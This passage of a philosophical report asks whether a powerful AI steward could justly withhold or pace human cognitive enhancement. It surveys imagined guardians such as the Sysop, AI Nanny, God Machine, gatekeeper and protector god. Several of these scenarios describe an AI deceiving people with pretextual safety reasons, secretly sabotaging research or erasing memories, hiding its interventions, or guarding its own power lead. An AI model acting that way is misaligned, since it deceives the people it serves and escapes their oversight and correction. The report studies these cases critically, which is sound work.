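# Security reasons an aligned AI might withhold or pace human enhancement

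## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Human enhancement means raising a person's abilities beyond what health requires, whether by drugs, surgery, gene editing, implants or computing. Philosophers and doctors have argued about it for decades, mostly in relation to medicine, sport and parents' choices for their children. They have seldom had to consider what should happen when only a powerful AI can grant an enhancement and the same AI also keeps everyone else safe.

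Suppose an AI system prevents wars and pandemics, and has dealt honestly with a woman for years. She asks it to make her a thousand times more capable. She is well and accepts the risks to herself, and the system has the means to do it. It answers "not yet" and says that agreeing might harm other people. She cannot follow the forecast behind that reason, which is partly why she asked to be enhanced. Could the answer be right, and how would she find out if it were not?

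In this report, a steward is a powerful AI whose role is to look after humanity's safety and interests, and which can enforce its decisions. A steward is aligned if it actually aims at people's good, rather than only appearing to. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches which decisions an aligned steward might leave to people. The post considers all the lives a person could lead, except those in which something rewrites her brain into something else. What she decides across the remaining lives counts as her own decision, and a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best human minds) could carry it out without taking the decision from her. Some of these lives include improvements to her thinking, but only mild ones. A thousandfold increase is not mild, and even a steward that did not see her as a threat might question whether she would still be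 the one making the decisions afterwards.

Here, enhancement means a lasting increase in a person's own abilities, especially cognitive ones, by biological, implanted or digital means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the narrower sense usual in ethics, which covers only biomedical interventions that go beyond restoring or sustaining health. The entry also notes that no technology is an enhancement technology in itself, because the same ankle operation can treat one cyclist's injury and give another cyclist an edge. An AI that withheld the technologies used for enhancement would therefore withhold treatments too.

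Uplift is any gain in what a person can do, whether from enhancement or from using an AI tool. *AI as IA* (2025), a study of AI as a means of "intellectual augmentation", distinguishes tools that leave the user unchanged from interventions that alter her cognitive functioning, and raises more serious concerns about safety and mental liberty for the latter. The distinction also matters for the safety of others. A steward can log the use of a tool, make it refuse some requests and grant others, or switch it off, but cannot do the same to an ability that has become part of someone without intervening in her brain.

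Withholding means refusing enhancement with no stated end. Pacing means allowing it in steps, which can be set by time, by size of increase, or by who receives it. If the steward says "not yet" but never says what it is waiting for, that amounts to withholding. Declining to help would make nobody safer if a clinic then sold the woman the same enhancement, so a steward that withholds or paces enhancement to protect others must also stop the clinic, and stop her from enhancing herself.

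*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which humans pace an AI. A fictional company, OpenMind, lets the abilities of an AI called Emma rise in increments, reverses any gain that exceeds the increment, and blocks some capacities in advance, including self-improvement and the power to change her own values. The paper calls this "wrongful stunting" and holds that doing the same to a human would be wrong. That judgement may not fully apply to a steward, because OpenMind takes away abilities Emma has gained, whereas the woman keeps everything she had. The difference shrinks if the steward prevents people from improving themselves, and disappears if the steward reverses improvements they have already made.

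Parity is the level at which enhanced people could understand, check and bargain with the steward as equals. They need not match it in everything, since checking a plan is often easier than devising one. Parity may still be a long way off. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up the biological brain, either by replacing it part by part or by scanning it into a computer. If he is right, a steward that permits only biological enhancement would rule out parity.

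### How large a gain

The security worry grows with the size of the enhancement, and the proposals differ enormously in size. The smaller ones are measured in IQ points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis based on the genetics of 2016 and 2017, estimates that parents could gain at most 9 points by choosing the best of ten embryos. The result would be one more bright child, and the method can't enhance an adult who asks for it.

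*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* considers much larger gains, though its author says the numbers in its summary table are made up. The author's optimistic ceiling for editing the brain cells of living adults is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. For a child grown from a cell with a chosen genome, the estimate is more than 50 points. The estimate for the child relies on existing genetic scores, which explain over 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, a little over one third. Selecting a genome ten standard deviations up on the score should then raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This assumes that genetic effects measured among ordinary people keep adding up far outside the ordinary range, which nobody has tested.

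An extra 30 IQ points would put an average person in roughly the top one in 44, and an extra 50 in the top one in 2,300. People that able already exist, and courts, employers and neighbours deal with them. The same author aims for people seven standard deviations above the mean, which would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. Probably nobody that able has ever lived.

IQ ranks people, so "a thousand times more capable" means nothing on its scale, but the phrase does mean something for a digital mind, a person who runs as software. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, a blog essay on the economic and social effects of such minds, points out that software can be copied instantly and exactly, and supposes that a digital person could run faster than a biological one, "perhaps by thousands or millions of times". She could make hundreds of copies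 of herself to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the copy that did best. At a thousand times human speed, a year of thought would take her less than nine hours. A thousand copies at that speed would do a million years of work every year. That is closer to the output of a small country's workforce than to that of one clever person, and the copies would share a single purpose, at least at first.

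Human science is far from building such minds. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains, and that even a generous count of neighbouring fields stays under 5,000. According to the *Overview*, researchers know little about what happens inside neurons over periods longer than about five seconds, and an emulation would have to reproduce those slow processes. These limits reflect how much effort humans have spent so far, and a steward that outperformed human researchers could change them quickly. The woman's request is therefore set in a world where the science is no longer the obstacle.

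### Which reasons concern security

A security reason for refusing her rests on harm to other people. A steward could have other good reasons, but it helps to set them aside early because they call for different remedies.

Her own safety is one reason to refuse. The *Overview* notes that today's gene editors damage DNA and that current brain electrodes kill more neurons than they record. A steward that refused on those grounds would be acting like a cautious doctor, and the dispute would be the old one about whether a competent adult may take risks with her own body. She cannot, however, accept risks on behalf of her neighbours, and some enhancements can endanger both her and them. The *Overview* also warns that an emulated brain might have distorted or alien values. That would be a calamity for her first, but a mind with alien values and a thousand times her speed would also be a danger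 to everyone else.

Fairness is another concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the fear that enhancement will split society into a "genobility" and the "genpoor". Sharing an advantage can sometimes make it fair: when a new kind of swimsuit threatened to give some teams an edge at the Sydney Olympics, the organisers provided it to all of them. Sharing does not remove danger in the same way, because giving everybody the ability to kill a million people would be completely fair but would increase the number of people who could do it, though it might also increase the number able to stop them.

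The steward may also be unable to do what she asks. Today that would be the true reason for nearly any refusal of a large enhancement. A steward that claimed to be unable when it had the means would be lying.

Three security reasons remain. The first is destructive power, since a person with vastly greater abilities could cause vastly greater harm, on purpose or by accident. The second is escape from accountability. Other people restrain wrongdoers only as long as they can detect wrongdoing and respond to it, and an enhanced person might move beyond their reach. The third is the undoing of safeguards, because she might be able to dismantle a protection that the steward maintains for everyone, such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction or on building a rival superintelligence.

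These worries did not begin with AI stewards. According to the *Encyclopedia*, critics of genetic enhancement have long feared that more powerful post-humans would enslave or exterminate everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative claims, brings the worries closer to the woman's case. They expect advanced AI to speed up inventions that make the means of global destruction widely available. They think society will need the power to see what happens inside privately owned computers, because crimes could take place there unseen. They also think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. In that last case, people could lose the protection of an equal vote without any violence.

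Enhancement might also improve security. The *Overview* is motivated by the belief that people alive now are not able enough to create advanced AI safely, and that raising human intelligence is the solution. A steward that refuses the woman on security grounds should therefore explain both the safety it gains by refusing and the safety it gives up. It can also choose between blocking harmful acts and blocking growth in ability itself, and she would lose very different things in each case.

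### Why the same answer could come from two stewards

A benevolent steward might say "not yet" because it has worked out that a thousandfold increase now would put millions of lives at risk, while a self-serving one might say the same thing because people who became its equals could take away its position. The woman's daily life would be the same in either case for a long time.

The self-serving steward does not have to be cruel. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong post, describes AIs that care about humanity only slightly, enough to keep it in comfort on a sliver of the available matter and computing power. People there live well, but they cannot grow to the level of the AIs in charge because the AIs prefer to spend the necessary resources on other things. Its author thinks this is the most likely result of the current course of AI development, and gives rough odds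 of 20% to extinction and 2% to humanity securing a large share of the universe. Asked about a remark that the AIs would make humanity harmless, the author explained that people might have no direct access to the physical world, so that hosting them never used more resources than the AIs had planned. An AI in that position could truthfully tell the woman that her enhancement raised a safety concern, but the concern would be for its own resources.

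She would need the ability she wants in order to check the steward's reasons for refusing it. Below parity she has to take the steward's forecast on trust, and a policy of withholding keeps her below parity. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the actual reason for the decision, or that would not by itself support it. Detecting one here requires tests that do not depend on her matching the steward's intellect. The difficulty would remain even if the steward were aligned, because an aligned steward could overestimate the danger, and she would be no better able to detect that mistake than a lie.

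### What the evidence can and cannot show

Nobody has observed a steward, aligned or otherwise, so all the evidence comes from something else that resembles one in part.

Writers have imagined benevolent AI guardians in some detail, including rules about what people may do. Their stories and proposals can help us judge whether a set of rules is consistent and what living under it would be like. They are not evidence of how a real system would behave, because the writer decides both what the guardian wants and how things turn out.

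Philosophical arguments and simple models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how the chance of a catastrophe changes as more people become able to cause one. The assumptions have to come from elsewhere. The *Encyclopedia* remarks that much of the literature on the ethics of enhancement leans towards thought experiments set in the future, and a writer can assume any probability in a thought experiment.

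Studies of real people can show whether those with higher measured ability commit more or less violence and crime. They are the only direct measurements of the link between ability and harm, and they cover only the human range of ability. A finding about people with an IQ of 130 might extend to someone who gained 30 points by gene editing, but applying it to a thousand fast copies of one person would be a guess.

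Governments and other powerful bodies have restricted what people could learn, own or do in the name of security. The historical record can show whether temporary limits ended and whether the stated reason was the real one. But the people who imposed these limits had much the same abilities as the people under them, and usually needed their labour, taxes or consent. A steward might need nothing from the people it restricts, which would remove one of the pressures that have ended past restrictions.

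The closest existing case is the limits that AI companies place on their own systems, which already refuse some requests because other people could be harmed. But these limits restrict uplift from a tool and leave the user's own abilities unchanged. The companies also face competitors, customers and courts, and a user who dislikes a refusal can often try another product, while the woman in the story has nowhere else to ask.

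## Imagined AI guardians and what each would forbid

A steward can protect people from an enhanced neighbour by limiting her actions or her abilities. An act limit blocks harmful actions but lets abilities grow. A capacity limit blocks growth in ability, whatever the person intends. The woman who asked to become a thousand times more capable would stay as she is under a capacity limit, while an act limit would grant her wish but block any harmful actions she attempted.

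Several writers have designed AI guardians in enough detail to show what kind of limits they would impose. These writers were worried about wars between superintelligences, runaway technology and murder rather than the woman's question, and enhancement is only a minor part of their designs. One advantage is that none of them shaped a design to make refusing enhancement look good or bad.

### The Sysop

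*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a book-length plan for an AI that would benefit people and not harm them. Towards the end, Yudkowsky guesses that such an AI, once far more intelligent than humans, would become the "Sysop", or system operator, a single operating system underlying the whole Solar System and later all of human space.

Yudkowsky arrives at this guess through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software inside "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that hold trillions of citizens or more. The polises are at peace, and Yudkowsky complains that Egan skips over the reason. He doesn't know whether attack or defence would be stronger at the limit of technology, and he sees a problem either way. If attack is stronger, a single aggressor can start a war that nobody can shelter from. If defence is stronger, nobody can break into a polis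 to stop its rulers from creating and torturing trillions of victims, which he calls the "hell polis" problem.

Yudkowsky also doubts that a peaceful set of polises could arise. If new superhuman AIs keep appearing, each running a polis according to its own values, most may be good and a few may be wicked but keep to themselves. Eventually, though, one will be an aggressor and take over everyone not protected by an existing superintelligence. He compares this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. The comparison holds only if new powers keep appearing and the chance of an aggressor never falls to zero. A coalition of good polises that screened newcomers might keep out aggressors without a Sysop, though it would have to be nearly as watchful as one.

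Both problems come from independence. Yudkowsky fears a ruler whose territory nobody else can enter, and he thinks such a ruler would be dangerous even with ordinary intelligence. His remedy therefore does not limit intelligence. He imagines a person who dislikes interference and can do anything he wants with the matter he controls, but who gets an "illegal operation" error if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house. Yudkowsky admits that the picture is childish and far too human, and offers it only to show that an all-powerful guardian need not meddle. The Sysop would also keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth, to stop anyone there from launching a hell polis or creating an AI on a home computer in order to torment it.

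Under this guardian the woman could grow as much as she liked. Yudkowsky expects every human being to grow endlessly in mind, intelligence and strength of personality. The only limit appears in a footnote and concerns resources. He suggests dividing the available mass among the six billion people then alive, and requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give it a minimum allotment, perhaps enough computing power to run at full speed as a transhuman for as long as the universe lasts. If the Sysop counted copies as citizens, a woman who wanted a thousand copies of herself would have to provide each one's allotment from her own share. Yudkowsky wants to stop humanity from "cloning itself into abject poverty", but the rule would also reduce a security threat by limiting how large a workforce one person could make from copies of herself. He adds that the rule might be unnecessary if computing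 power were abundant enough.

Yudkowsky favours the Sysop because of what he predicts would happen without it, and does not build it into his AI as a goal. He sets no end date for it, but he accepts that the case for it would fail if someone showed that neither problem it is meant to solve exists, or that it would not help. He lists claims that would favour many separate civilisations instead, including that no single entity can be trusted with power and that relying on a single system is unsafe. He treats these as factual questions for the AI to settle, so the AI would be deciding whether it or anyone else should have supreme power. This worries him little because he thinks the tendency to abuse power evolved in humans and that minds in general need not share it. But he concedes that his view of how much power the AI should acquire depends on this being true.

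*Creating Friendly AI* also works out a method for people to pace an AI. Yudkowsky imagines a primitive self-improving system that makes about 1,000 improvements to itself on a normal day. If 50,000 accumulate without a programmer's approval, the system stops seeking further improvement. At 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down. Programmers who watch and approve as they go can let it run at full speed. Applied to the woman, this method would let her grow as fast as other people could check on her growth, with no fixed schedule. Yudkowsky also thinks that a permanent delay, or a string of temporary ones that merely excuse a loss of nerve, is probably impossible to justify in any sound system of goals. He is writing about humans who hold back an AI, but the point seems to apply to an AI that holds back humans too.

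### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought nobody knew how to build anything like Yudkowsky's AI. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a weaker, temporary "AI Nanny", which would stand about as far above humans as humans stand above apes. It would run worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. Its purpose would be to hold off the Singularity, the point at which superhuman intelligence changes the world beyond prediction, until people had worked out how to bring it about safely.

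Goertzel gives the Nanny seven built-in goals. It is strongly inhibited from changing its goals, from rapidly changing its own intelligence, and from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods such as food and housing. It must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, and it must listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals. It must also stop anyone from developing technology that could keep it from achieving the other six goals.

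His argument has five premises. Halting technological progress is impractical. As technology advances, people can do greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. People will become less and less able to monitor what others are developing. A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. Finally, a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. He calls the last a value judgement and the other four likely but uncertain.

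If doing damage takes less and less intelligence, a guardian would do better to ration tools than intelligence. Yet intelligence plainly matters in Goertzel's example of the danger, "a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young nerds" who join up with terrorists. Both can be true if brilliant people invent weapons that less able people can then use. In that case the Nanny would want to control invention, and greatly enhanced people would be the most likely inventors.

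Goertzel doesn't mention enhancement in the seven goals, and he doesn't oppose it. He hopes that some copies of him will gradually rise to "godhood" by fusing with AI minds, and he wants the same for everyone who would like it. But he rules out humans becoming the Nanny's equals, at least during its term, in his reply to an objection based on Steve Omohundro's work. Omohundro argued that AI systems in general would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this argument fits an AI competing with rough equals, whereas the Nanny would be smarter and more powerful than any human, and one of its goals would be to keep things that way for 200 years.

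Goertzel's Nanny would stop anyone or anything from becoming more capable than itself. He answers the worry that it might seek power by having it aim, among other things, to preserve its superior power. When a critic asks how the Nanny would spot a machine smarter than itself before someone finished building it, he compares the Nanny to a friendly, intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. Such supervision works only while the gap in ability stays wide, so the design leaves him little choice but to have the Nanny protect its lead. If people start to close the gap, the Nanny can't restore it, because it isn't allowed to improve itself quickly.

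The mandate against threatening technologies would therefore cover large enhancements. Anything that could stop the Nanny would threaten all of its goals, including the abolition of disease. An aligned guardian would need some such clause to do its work, but a guardian that only wanted to stay in charge could use the same clause to justify its refusals. The Nanny's other goals give the woman only limited help. The inhibition against unpopular actions protects her if a strong majority would oppose the refusal, but not if most people are indifferent or frightened of her. The duty to listen lets her argue that the Nanny has misread its mandate, but the Nanny decides whether she is right, and Goertzel concedes that it might misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded.

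Goertzel calls the Nanny's 200-year term "somewhat arbitrary". If people solved the hard problems after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and he recommends patience, since they would be having a pretty good time. If nobody had solved them after 200 years, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. His answer to the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw shortly after launch is "Oops." Even if the handover went to plan, control would pass to a more intelligent AI, so the end of the Nanny's term would not by itself make people equal to the AI that replaced it. In a paper published the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel also allows for a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity "eternally", which is hard to reconcile with his fifth premise.

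Goertzel calls the idea odious, in the same way that government is odious and apparently necessary. He invites readers to think about the Nanny and its alternatives, but does not recommend starting to build it.

### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) defend moral enhancement, the use of biomedical means to make people more altruistic and just. They imagine an AI guardian in the year 2050, when scientists can modify the neurons of embryos so that the cells signal when they fire and respond to invisible light. A planet-wide network passes the signals to the God Machine, a self-improving computer that follows the thoughts, desires and intentions of every human being and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

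The machine leaves people almost complete freedom. When someone intends to murder and will inevitably act on it, the machine steps in and the would-be murderer "changes his mind". It ignores small lies and infidelities because it acts only above a threshold of harm. By 2050 it rarely has to act, since biomedical and other means have also strengthened people's altruism and sense of justice.

Of the guardians here, the God Machine comes closest to a pure act limit. The woman could become a thousand times more capable, and it would do nothing unless she decided to kill, torture or do something comparably grave. Even her becoming more dangerous would not matter, because in this story a dangerous person who makes no such decision is harmless.

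Critics have mostly attacked the loss of freedom. John Harris argues that being good means choosing, on the basis of evidence and argument, not to do wrong, and in *Moral Blindness* he insists that happening to do no evil is not enough. Persson and Savulescu reply in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You weigh the reasons and decide rightly by yourself, so the mechanism never operates. You could not have done otherwise, yet you seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else because you acted for the same reasons. Similarly, someone who stays in a room because she wants to be there is staying freely, even if the door is locked without her knowledge.

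This reply shows fairly well how people could still deserve praise and blame, but it is a weaker answer to an objection that the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises in *Better living through chemistry*. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means the absence of domination. A person is dominated when she is subject to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does. By that standard, the God Machine makes people unfree even when it doesn't intervene, though they may still deserve praise for what they do.

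Persson and Savulescu partly answer the question of who controls the machine. An elected assembly could review it regularly and decide the borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing innocent people, would be on a permanent list of forbidden acts, and others on a permanent list of permitted ones. If members of the assembly were about to move an act off either list, the machine would change their minds. The permanent lists make its interference less arbitrary, which should matter to anyone who worries about domination, but they also prevent people from correcting mistakes in them. If enhancement were on the permitted list, a frightened majority could never ban it. If it were a borderline case, the assembly could review it, and Persson and Savulescu think the argument for preventing a borderline act grows stronger once people start to commit it often.

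Savulescu and Persson accept that the God Machine takes away more than the law does, because it makes people unable to commit the crimes it forbids instead of punishing them afterward. A review of the debate, *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, quotes their argument that the absence of victims would outweigh any such loss. It also cites Bronstein, a critic who doubts that moral perfection is worth a large loss of autonomy. That doubt is a weaker objection to the God Machine, which would still let people lie and cheat on their taxes.

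Blocking an act leaves its motive in place. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* treats this as a problem of definition, citing a common account of moral enhancement that requires better motives. It is also a practical problem for a steward. If a thousand people want to commit murder and only a machine prevents them, the people around them are safe only as long as the machine works.

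The story also does not discuss a limit on the God Machine's capacity. The machine reads minds through modified neurons and can follow only the kinds of mind it can read. If the woman replaced her neurons with faster hardware or had herself scanned into a computer, the machine might lose track of her unless it could also read whatever she had become. To keep its promise, it would have to refuse any enhancement that made a mind unreadable to it.

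### The gatekeeper and the protector god

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sketches a dozen futures with advanced AI, two of which have guardians that do far less than the Sysop or the Nanny. The "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose one goal is to prevent anyone from creating another, while interfering as little as possible. It watches for attempts, discourages or distracts the researchers and, if all else fails, sabotages their work, perhaps by secretly erasing their memories of it. It would not intervene in anything else, even if people caused great suffering or drove themselves extinct.

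The gatekeeper has the shortest list of prohibitions, but it may be the strictest guardian for the woman. Tegmark's world has people who have merged with machines, so modest enhancement is allowed. But a person a thousand times more capable than any human alive would probably count as a superintelligence. The ban on building one would then limit how capable she could become, as well as what she could do. The gatekeeper would have no reason to lift this limit, because its only goal has no end. Tegmark notes that critics would accuse it of stopping technological progress forever.

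Tegmark's "protector god" looks after people's happiness but hides, so that they feel in control of their lives and many doubt that it exists. He remarks that, apart from the hiding, it resembles Goertzel's Nanny. He also notes that it might hold back human technology so that its own stays far enough ahead to escape detection. Under such a guardian, the woman would see promising research fail for what looked like ordinary reasons. Nobody would tell her "not yet", so she would have no forecast to challenge and nobody to ask about it.

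### Where each guardian steps in

| Guardian | What it forbids | How it enforces | When it ends | What happens to enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Attacks on others; creating minds in order to abuse them | Controls matter and refuses the harmful operation | No date; the case for it lapses if its predictions fail | No ceiling on a person's growth; copies may need their own share of resources |
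| AI Nanny | Technologies that threaten its other goals | Worldwide surveillance and a force of robots | Cedes control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years; people may relaunch it | Nobody may match the Nanny during its term |
| God Machine | Murder, torture, rape and comparable acts | Reads minds and changes the decision | No date; an assembly may review the borderline cases | Free, as long as the machine can still read the mind |
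| Gatekeeper | Any other superintelligence | Discouragement, distraction, sabotage | Never | Free below the level of superintelligence |
| Protector god | Whatever would harm people or reveal it | Hidden interventions | No date | Possible only well below the guardian's own level |

Someone who does harm usually gains the ability, decides to use it, prepares and then acts, and the guardians intervene at different stages. The Nanny intervenes earliest, when somebody develops the technology that makes the harm possible. The God Machine intervenes when someone decides to do harm, and the Sysop can wait until the act is about to happen, such as when someone has pointed a laser at a house.

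A guardian that steps in later leaves people more freedom but needs more surveillance. To block murders at the moment of decision, the God Machine has to read everybody's thoughts all the time. Persson and Savulescu respond that nobody accuses an all-knowing God of violating privacy, so perhaps there is no right to privacy. That may persuade a believer, but many people would mind a computer knowing what they think. A capacity limit needs less surveillance, because a steward that only had to stop large enhancements could watch laboratories, clinics and computing centres without reading ordinary people's thoughts. Some people might prefer to stay as they are and keep their thoughts private, while others would accept total surveillance if it let them enhance themselves. The Nanny combines both drawbacks, since it has surveillance everywhere and also stops anyone from reaching its level.

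A steward could decide this person by person. It could offer the woman her enhancement on condition that it may read her mind and block her gravest decisions, and leave her neighbours unmonitored. If she accepted, the size of the increase alone would no longer justify a refusal, and the steward would have to show that limiting her actions would fail.

### When act limits would fail

Act limits depend on recognising the harmful act in time. That is easy with Yudkowsky's laser, but harder when the harm results from many steps that are each innocent on their own. If a thousand copies of one person each did a small part of a project, and only one knew what the parts were for, a guardian watching the other 999 would see nothing wrong. The God Machine would detect the one copy's guilty intention if it could read her mind.

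A guardian that works through intentions would have more trouble preventing accidents, because there is no harmful intention to find. Persson and Savulescu mention in passing that their machine might also prevent people from doing terrible things unintentionally. To do that, it would have to foresee results that the people themselves had missed. A superhuman machine could probably do this with ordinary people, but with a greatly enhanced scientist working on something entirely new, it would have to predict the outcome of experiments that nobody had run.

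The guardian's speed also matters. Yudkowsky insists that his counter of improvements should run a check each time the system improves itself, because a lot can happen in an hour. At a thousand times human speed, the woman would get about six weeks of thought in an hour and more than two and a half years between daily inspections. Something at least as fast as she is would have to apply her act limits. The God Machine would be fast enough, since it intervenes in nanoseconds, but a guardian that relied on robots and surveillance cameras might not be. She might also learn to deceive or disable the guardian, and that danger depends on how strong the guardian is compared with her.

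Other dangers involve no forbidden act. A person who mass-produced voters, the case that Bostrom and Shulman raise, would do nothing violent, and each of her copies would vote legally. A guardian could respond by banning copies above a certain number or by taking away their votes. The ban is a capacity limit, while losing the vote would reduce the copies' rights as citizens but not their abilities. Yudkowsky's resource rule would only slow the process, since a million copies with a million allotments could still outvote their neighbours.

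A guardian that misses a reversible harm can repair it afterwards, for example by returning stolen money or rerunning an election, but it cannot undo the release of an engineered plague. The case for capacity limits is therefore strongest where a single missed act would cause irreversible harm.

### What stories of this kind can establish

These designs cannot show how often such an act would get through. Yudkowsky assumes that his deck of cards contains an ace of spades, and he does not estimate how many good AIs would come before the aggressor. Goertzel supports his premises with recent trends and what seems to him common sense. Persson and Savulescu claim less than either, since they doubt that anyone will build a God Machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to ask whether the disgust most people feel at the idea can be rationally justified.

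The machine's defenders find nothing wrong with it, while Harris calls it "horrific" and thinks they undervalue the freedom to do wrong. Many people share each of these intuitions. The disagreement is informative because the machine in the story never malfunctions or abuses its position. Anyone who still objects must object to the power itself, and making the machine more accurate or kinder won't satisfy them. If the objection disappears under those conditions, the worry was about error or corruption, and real stewards could give plenty of reason to worry about both.

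Thought experiments are also useful for showing what a rule implies. The gatekeeper's ban on rival machines also applies to people, and the Nanny can't do its job without limiting human ability, even though its inventor wants to become something like a god. These implications hold regardless of how likely the guardians are. Whether a real steward would need a similar limit depends on how much damage one very capable person could do before anyone stopped her.

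## The argument from destructive power

In the article *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), Persson and Savulescu argued that making people cleverer could put everybody in danger. They developed the argument in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They had in mind drugs, implants and genetic changes in a world of ordinary governments, but a steward could make much the same argument to the woman who asks for a thousandfold increase.

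### Five claims

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their own summary of the article before attacking it. In plainer words, it has five steps:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing good on the same scale.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups, and even individuals, to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons.
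3. Among billions of people, a few will be immoral enough to want to do so, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet bring about a moral improvement of that size, and nobody is likely to soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect" for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the badness until people find and apply effective means of moral enhancement.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, a reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu say that a few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons in the mid-20th century. They expect many more people, perhaps millions, to gain it this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. The worst outcome they have in mind is ultimate harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on the planet impossible forever. They argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple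 tools and is a poor fit for people who can affect the whole planet.

Their conclusion is milder than it first appears. They deny Harris's claim that they want cognitive enhancement put on hold until moral enhancement is ready, because scientists may need cognitive enhancement to discover how to make people more moral, and they ask why we can't have both. Harris's reading does have some support. The 2008 article says that a few malevolent people would be enough to raise the risk unacceptably, and that eliminating this risk would take a moral enhancement of "all of us". Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* also quotes its phrase about reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future". On either reading, the objection no longer applies once people are moral enough to handle their new powers, so a steward that relied on it would have to tell the woman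 what moral improvement it was waiting for.

Enhancement could increase the danger in two ways. An enhanced person might build a weapon that nobody else could build, or enhanced scientists might discover something that anyone could then use. Persson and Savulescu's second claim is mostly about the second way. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls such discoveries "recipes for ruin", meaning instructions that a person of ordinary education and means could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says nobody knows of one today, but thinks people will probably find some if discovery continues under existing institutions.

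A steward could deal with recipes for ruin without limiting anyone's intelligence. It could let the woman grow as capable as she liked and impose an act limit that stops her from publishing or using a dangerous recipe. But if she were so capable that she needed no recipe, the act limit would have to restrain her directly. Nielsen makes the related point that raising human intelligence might help defend against a rogue AI, but might also backfire by creating new opportunities for misuse.

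### Whether it is easier to harm than to help

Persson and Savulescu's first example was the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. The killings took a couple of minutes, and Persson and Savulescu remarked that people can almost never save 32 lives in that time. Harris calls this claim "manifestly absurd". Someone who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may save more than 32 people. In December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight carrying 290 people, overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb. Officials can vote to fund vaccines in a few minutes and save thousands or even millions of lives. Vaccines took a long time to develop, but so did handguns, and both work quickly once they exist.

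In their reply, Persson and Savulescu say that Harris overlooks how rarely people get the chance to save many lives. Almost any driver in a busy town could kill several people today by steering into a crowd. To save as many, the driver would have to come across people in mortal danger and be able to rescue them, and most drivers never do. Persson and Savulescu cite an estimate that people in rich countries can save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to charity. But donors can do so only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built efficient charities. For a fair comparison, we would have to imagine equally efficient agencies for killing.

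They also give a more general reason. A person's life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them can end it, while keeping her alive requires maintaining them all. They compare a life to a house of cards. Worthwhile life on Earth is fragile in the same way. A superpower could end it with nuclear weapons, but nobody could guarantee that it will continue forever, which would be an equally large good. Harris objects that someone who kills a madman just before he sets off a doomsday machine saves the world as quickly as the madman would have destroyed it. They reply that the rescuer saves it only until another madman or an asteroid threatens it.

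That answer seems right, and it matters to a steward. If a single failure is irreversible, defenders have to stop every attack. But the size of the danger also depends on how many people try and how often they succeed, and neither follows from that asymmetry. The World Health Organization's programme to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, while Persson and Savulescu argue that a deliberate release could kill as many people far more quickly. A steward that could detect an outbreak on its first day and vaccinate a continent within a week would make attackers and defenders much more equal.

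The woman may not want to hurt anyone. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, concede that people rarely harm others as an end in itself. But they argue that the ease of harming still matters, because it makes the accidental effects of people's actions more likely to be harmful than beneficial. If they are right, a steward can't rely on the woman's good intentions alone, since greater power would also make her accidents larger.

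### The danger of enhancing nobody

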